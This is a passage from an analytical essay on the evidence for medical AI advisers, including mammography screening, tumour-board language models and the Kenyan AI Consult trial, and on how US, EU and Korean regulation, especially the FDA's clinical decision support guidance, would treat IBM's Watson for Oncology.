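The best evidence that large trials of medical AI are feasible is a Swedish trial in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomised between April 2021 and December 2022. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot possible cancers.

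Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a negative result.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between scheduled screenings, sometimes because the mammogram missed them. The researchers chose this over the number of cancers found because some cancers would never have caused harm. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction, but the results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers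 had set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded. They did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many harmless cancers screening found.

The trial is an imperfect model for testing Watson. A biopsy, or a cancer that appears before the next screening, shows fairly soon whether a radiologist's reading was right, but nobody can see how a patient would have done on a different treatment plan. A national screening programme also provides a hundred thousand women, all having the same test, in under two years. The screening software saved so much work that it was worth having even if it was no better than a second radiologist, as long as it was no worse. Hospitals had to pay for Watson, and at Jupiter a nurse had to spend time on it, so it had to improve care or save doctors enough time to justify this.

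### Language models as advisers

Research on language models that advise on cancer treatment has so far mostly repeated the Watson studies on a smaller scale. Wu and colleagues found 15 studies, with 10 to 171 patients each, that compared the models' advice with the decisions of tumour boards. Together they covered 646 cases, about as many as Manipal's Watson study alone. Across four studies of breast cancer, with 10 or 20 cases each, ChatGPT-3.5's advice matched the board's decisions from 16% to 83% of the time. None of the models was newer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

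Newer studies are larger, but not necessarily better designed. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three models for treatment recommendations for 13,614 Korean liver cancer patients and compared the advice with the doctors' decisions and with survival. The patients were diagnosed between 2008 and 2020, before any of the models existed. Any link between matching advice and longer survival could therefore be confounded in the same way as Watson's results in Qingdao.

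A few researchers have tested models on patients whose treatment was still undecided. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models at a head and neck tumour board in Mainz, Germany. The models ran on an ordinary laptop so that patient data never left the hospital. The board discussed each of 17 patients as usual and saw the models' advice only after making a decision. It then changed one recommendation because a model had flagged a finding on a scan that nobody had followed up.

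That catch is useful, but it differs from picking a better treatment. Board members also flagged potentially hazardous information in 27% of their ratings of one model and 17% of their ratings of the other. Both models were far weaker than the best available. The study had 17 patients and no comparison group, so it shows little more than that a board can work this way.

The strongest trial so far is in primary care. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool, AI Consult, that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Penda and OpenAI first compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, their 2025 report, describes fewer clinical errors among clinicians who had the tool, but no significant difference in how patients said they were doing.

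Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with the same symptoms, a missed diagnosis or an unplanned transfer to a hospital. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group.

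Those raw figures make the tool look slightly harmful, but some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. One supplied 585 patients to the comparison group and 90 to the AI group, while another supplied 401 and 1,088. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. They estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, which was optimistic.

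Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans better in the AI group. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is accurate but omits that the main outcome showed no clear benefit. Most patients at these clinics recover whatever the clinician does, so better plans may have had little room to help within two weeks. Showing an effect on hospital admissions and deaths could require more than 100,000 patients.

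The trial also suggests that clinicians often fail to act fully on good advice. Reviewers checked 1,000 of the red alerts and considered about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed the advice completely in only 195 cases. The reviewers considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases, and in most of those the clinicians must have ignored at least some sound advice.

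Sánchez describes a similar result from a randomised trial on written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital therefore can't use a model's performance on its own to predict how well doctors will do when they use it.

### How far the comparison with Watson goes

Many of Watson's technical limits do not apply to language models, so Watson's failure alone is not a good reason to expect them to fail. Doctors had to train Watson on each cancer by hand. The GPT-4o model used in Kenya already had general medical knowledge and worked from clinicians' ordinary notes, with instructions to follow Kenyan guidelines. Reading notes was the task that had long delayed the MD Anderson project. Running the model cost about four cents per patient.

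Wu and colleagues point out that language models also sometimes make up plausible falsehoods, and that their advice depends on how a user words the question. They attribute both problems to a lack of "genuine clinical reasoning". That may be true of some of the models they reviewed, but studies of GPT-4o and its predecessors can't show that it's true of models two years newer.

Keeping the advice up to date still takes work. *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a company whose language model answers doctors' questions from medical literature, needed six to eight months of quality checks to add the NCCN cancer guidelines. That is much faster than training Watson, but a lung cancer guideline can change in a week.

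Current medical AI tools raise almost the same questions about evidence as Watson did. An OpenEvidence executive told the same panel that nearly 65% of American physicians use the product and ask it roughly two million questions a day. Johnetta Blakely, an oncologist in rural Tennessee, uses it to check what colleagues tell her, now that she more often sees cancers she once rarely treated. This is close to what Norden had in mind for Watson, and it may well be helping her patients. But Wu and colleagues, who searched the literature up to February 2025, complained of a lack of randomised trials of AI advice for tumour boards.

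Speakers at a cancer meeting in August 2026 illustrated the gap. One could cite the Swedish trial for AI that reads images. ASCO AI in Oncology's *ASCO Breakthrough* (2026) reports that another described unpublished work from her own laboratory on an AI agent that drafts immunotherapy plans. The agent draws on data from 3,000 patients, which is an improvement on cases invented by one or two doctors.

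Trials are also easier to run than they were in Watson's day. Penda could switch AI Consult on for some clinicians and off for others, and the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. Cancer trials would take longer but could use the same method. The commercial problem that Choi described remains, because a company whose product most doctors already use has little to gain from a trial and a lot to lose. The Gates Foundation funded the Kenyan research.

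## How the law treats software that advises doctors

IBM asked Congress to ensure that it could keep selling Watson without a trial. By January 2015, the company had spent two years arguing in Washington that Watson was not a medical device like a pacemaker and should not need lengthy clinical trials, according to the Star Tribune's *This medical supercomputer isn't a pacemaker, IBM tells Congress* (2015). The distinction has some force, because a pacemaker acts directly on the heart, while Watson's advice affects a patient only if a doctor follows it.

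Eric Topol, a genomics professor at the Scripps Research Institute, agreed with IBM. He said the software did not need the regulation that applies to devices used to treat patients, because doctors make the final diagnosis. But Topol had used Watson for something much less risky. He was looking for research subjects with previously unidentified conditions, and he excluded candidates whose conditions Watson could identify. A mistake would have meant losing a research subject. Arthur Caplan, who headed medical ethics at NYU Langone Medical Center, warned against being "seduced into thinking we've solved every problem" and wanted such software to go through clinical trials like other devices.

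A draft bill released that week would have given IBM most of what it wanted by creating a category of "health software" that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would not oversee. Janet Marchibroda of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a former IBM employee, said that Watson would fall into this category. The law that Congress passed in December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, has a narrower exemption. Software that recommends treatments qualifies only if the doctor can review the basis for its advice.

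Fierce Healthcare (2017) reports that IBM spent $26.4 million on lobbying across all subjects between 2013 and June 2017. IBM said that only a fraction went toward health software, so the total is poor evidence of what it spent on the exemption. The company kept lobbying after the law passed, with eight employees registered to work on the issue while the FDA decided how to interpret the law.

### The four conditions

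The Cures Act excludes software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the law firm Covington sets out in full. Watson for Oncology clearly met two of them and almost certainly met a third.

| Condition, in plain words | Did Watson for Oncology meet it? |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitors | Yes. It worked from details that staff typed in or that came from patients' records |
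| It displays or analyses medical information | Yes |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Almost certainly. Doctors were the users, though some showed the results to patients |
| Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for the advice independently, and not to rely primarily on it | Doubtful |

IBM could argue that the program met the fourth condition because it attached studies to its recommendations, so a doctor could read them and disagree. But the recommendations came from the training at Memorial Sloan Kettering, and the program looked up the studies separately. The studies were about the recommended treatment, but they may have had nothing to do with why the program chose it.

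Taewoo Kang, the South Korean breast cancer surgeon, ran into this problem when the program recommended a taxane and attached a study of patients unlike his own, Scientific American reported. As a specialist, he noticed the mismatch and could still judge the advice, but he couldn't review its basis, which the law requires that doctors be able to do. A general doctor might have taken the published study, which showed that the drug worked, as the reason for the recommendation.

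Published accounts of Watson for Oncology mention no FDA ruling on whether it was a device, so the agency probably never made one. The law on such software was unsettled when IBM began selling the program, about two years before the exemption existed. The exemption therefore can't explain why nobody reviewed the program during that time.

### When a label is enough

The word "intends" in the fourth condition may matter more than the rest of it. In *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), the law professors Barbara Evans and Pilar Ossorio point out that the software does not have to succeed in explaining itself to doctors. Its maker only has to intend that it should. (Ossorio is the same scholar who told reporters that products like Watson should have to prove themselves before sale.)

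The FDA judges a company's intent mainly by its labels and advertising. It has had little success in using customers' behavior to prove a different intent. A company could therefore avoid review by labeling its program for use "only under the supervision of a physician" and telling doctors to verify every recommendation. If doctors relied on the program anyway, the company's stated intent would probably still stand, even if the company knew they were doing so.

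The FDA could not stop the doctors either, because American law lets them use a device in ways its label does not cover. Evans and Ossorio call this off-label use and say that liability for injuries then generally falls on the doctor. The term is a little loose, since exempt software is not legally a device, but the FDA has even less power over something that isn't a device. They state the point about liability firmly in the body of the article, but their conclusion leaves open whether the law shifts liability from software makers to doctors.

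UB Songdo, the Mongolian hospital that had no cancer specialists and followed Watson nearly every time, is close to the situation they feared. American law did not apply there, but if a rural American hospital had done the same, IBM could have answered that it sold the program to support doctors' judgement.

Evans and Ossorio also argue that the FDA does not have to believe a company's claim about a product's intended use if the product could not possibly work that way. Their example is a company that sells a pig and says it is for flying. Similarly, if the FDA can show that a program is so opaque that users are unlikely to understand its recommendations, the agency can reject the company's claim that it meant users to review them.

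To do that, the agency needs some test of opacity. One suggestion is to limit how many variables an explanation may use. Another is to show a program's output to a group of doctors and ask, "Does this make any sense to you?" The second seems better because it tests the users the law is concerned with. It's hard to guess how Watson would have done. Some of its advice confused Kang, but most of its recommendations were standard treatments that any oncologist would recognise. A panel that saw only typical cases might have been satisfied.

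They also worry about overly strict rules. If the FDA treated all but the simplest programs as opaque, software that repeats published guidelines would reach doctors quickly, while software that learns from patients' results could wait years. Companies would also have less reason to make complex programs easier to understand. The worry is reasonable, but Watson is a poor example of what strict rules would have kept from patients. It did not learn from patients' results, and a simple program that applied national guidelines might well have been safer.

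Evans and Ossorio also note that exempt software falls outside the FDA's usual system for reporting harm, and that contracts for electronic record systems often stop hospitals from discussing faults in public. They wanted software makers to give up such contracts in return for the exemption. Doctors complained to IBM about Watson, but the public learned of some of their complaints only when internal slides leaked.

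### The FDA changes its reading

In December 2017 the FDA published a draft explaining how it would apply the exemption. Software that drew on public sources, such as clinical guidelines and approved drug labels, could qualify. The draft excluded software that gave advice based on non-public information, because a doctor could not check it. Watson would have had trouble meeting that rule, because nobody had published the judgements that Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors entered during training. Evans and Ossorio found the draft disappointing, mainly because it did not discuss machine learning.

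The final version, in September 2022, was stricter in a different way. The FDA now wanted exempt software to offer a list of options, and it treated programs that gave a single recommendation or calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease as devices. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, Senator Bill Cassidy complained in April 2024 that the agency had departed from the law. The list rule was also a poor guide to safety, because Watson's green, orange and red options would have fit it well whether or not the treatment in green was a good one.

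The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. A program may now recommend a single option if only one is clinically appropriate. The FDA still regards such a program as a device under the law, but has said it will not enforce the rules for devices, a policy known as enforcement discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency can withdraw this policy whenever it likes. In an August letter, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to make it permanent (AHA, 2026). Covington's lawyers add that the FDA has not explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. This could be a serious gap in cancer care, where specialists often disagree about whether there is only one appropriate treatment.

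Companies can also disclose less than before. The 2022 guidance called for so much detail about a program's workings that Gonzalez and Newberger considered it virtually impossible to provide. The FDA now recommends a summary of the general approach, with detail suited to the user. A summary is sensible for busy doctors, but it makes the independent-review condition easier to meet on paper.

The FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as a device. It moved its discussion of urgent decisions, and of doctors' tendency to trust automated advice, from the third condition to the fourth. Some commentators overstate how much the agency relaxed its position. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), for example, describes it as walking back its concern with both subjects.

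The change most relevant to Watson is the FDA's repeated insistence that recommendations rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed literature. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) includes programs that do not draw on such sources, and programs that nobody has properly validated, among the examples of software that remains a device. Where the advice comes from and whether it works are much better tests than the number of options on a screen.

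The guidance does not mention AI, although Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. A company whose language model answers doctors' questions therefore has to work out for itself what counts as the basis for an answer. Citations help, but a model can cite a real study for advice the study does not support, much as Watson did for Kang.

On 7 January the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software that counts as a medical device. This did not exempt any more software, and FDA guidance is not binding. But it left companies with less official advice on how to show that their products work in patients. A day earlier, the agency had loosened its approach to which products need such evidence. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has often been too cautious about low-risk software, but they still ask whether it has put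 innovation ahead of patient safety.

### The 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning systems such as language models that produce text or images. It proposed judging their risk on two scales. The first measures how independently the software acts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists its four steps:

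- giving information without directing anyone to act
- directing someone to act
- acting under a health professional's supervision
- acting entirely on its own

The other scale measures how much harm a wrong answer could cause if someone relied on it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk, while telling a patient how to adjust an insulin dose is high risk, though both are only advice. An instruction is still an instruction if the software adds "talk to your doctor". This is a welcome change from the reliance on labels that Evans and Ossorio criticised.

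Watson would rank fairly high in risk, because marking a treatment in green goes beyond giving neutral information and the wrong cancer drug can kill. The FDA is also considering whether software is riskier when used by generalists than by specialists (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). IBM thought generalists would benefit most from Watson.

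The FDA suggests testing these devices somewhat the way doctors are tested. A company would first run its product through standard tests of knowledge and safety, including whether it recognises when a patient must not have a drug. Such a test might well have caught the recommendation of bevacizumab for a man with severe bleeding. The company would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice, for example by running the product on past patients' data, running it alongside real care without showing anyone the output, having clinicians judge its answers, or carrying out a prospective study. The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study.

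The weaker options would have some of the same problems as Watson's agreement studies, since running software on past patients and comparing its advice with that of a panel of doctors is nearly what the researchers at Manipal did. Such a test can still catch dangerous advice, especially if the panel does not know which plan came from the software.

The most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, though it has an interest in the answer as a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Evans and Ossorio wrote in 2018 that for patients with very unusual combinations of traits, the only way to check a prediction may be to use the software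 and follow what happens. Lenz doubts the FDA will follow through, because it has endorsed the same trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

Monitoring would work less well for software that recommends treatments than its supporters suggest. A monitoring team can quickly spot software that recommends a forbidden drug. But if the software recommends a slightly worse drug, the harm may take years to appear, and without a comparison group the team may never notice it.

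The FDA had received more than 500 comments when RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, published its report *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce supported the two scales but asked the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device.

The Chamber has little reason to worry on that point for now, because the paper does not cover exempt software. The FDA states on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper changes no policy and is not even draft guidance. The agency also does not explain which generative AI products are devices, a gap that Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls critically important for many developers. Formal rules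 could be years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later.

A separate FDA project may be more relevant to exempt software. The Cures Act requires the agency to report on the risks and benefits of the software that the law removed from its oversight, and the agency was collecting views for that report in the summer of 2026. Because the usual reporting system doesn't cover exempt products, the FDA may find it hard to tell how much harm they have done.

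### Europe and South Korea

The European Union has no equivalent of the Cures Act exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, software that informs treatment decisions belongs at least in class IIa, and an independent body has to assess it before sale. Software belongs in the highest class, III, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, so a program that recommends chemotherapy would probably fall there. Makers of class III devices generally have to run a clinical investigation, although it need not be randomised. The older rules, in force when Danish doctors tried Watson, were looser. South Korea also classifies medical devices by risk, but its food and drug ministry's 2017 guidelines excluded software that only helps doctors find treatments in published literature and guidelines. That exclusion fits Watson as IBM advertised it better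 than the actual product, which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering trained.

### Would Watson need a trial today?

In the United States, the 2017 version of Watson for Oncology would probably count as a device under the FDA's current guidance. Its answers came from one or two doctors per cancer and sometimes departed from national guidelines, so it would be hard to call their source well understood and accepted. IBM could have replied that Memorial Sloan Kettering is one of the most respected cancer hospitals in the world and that the program cited peer-reviewed studies. IBM would also have made the initial judgment, because a maker that considers its software exempt can sell it without asking the FDA.

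Even if the FDA had reviewed Watson, it might not have asked for a clinical trial. Most devices reach the American market after their makers show that they are similar to a product already on sale, which usually doesn't require a trial. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc this way, a narrow tool that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Watson might have been too unusual to qualify, but the FDA can also accept new kinds of device on other evidence. A review would probably have made IBM reveal its case counts and error rates, and that alone might have kept the program off the market for a while. Europe's current rules come much closer to requiring a trial.

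IBM could also have changed the product. If it had followed Norden's advice to rely on standard guidelines, and had shown doctors which guideline each recommendation came from, the program would have had a good claim to the exemption. It would also have been safer, but with the exemption IBM could have sold it in the United States without showing that it helped patients.
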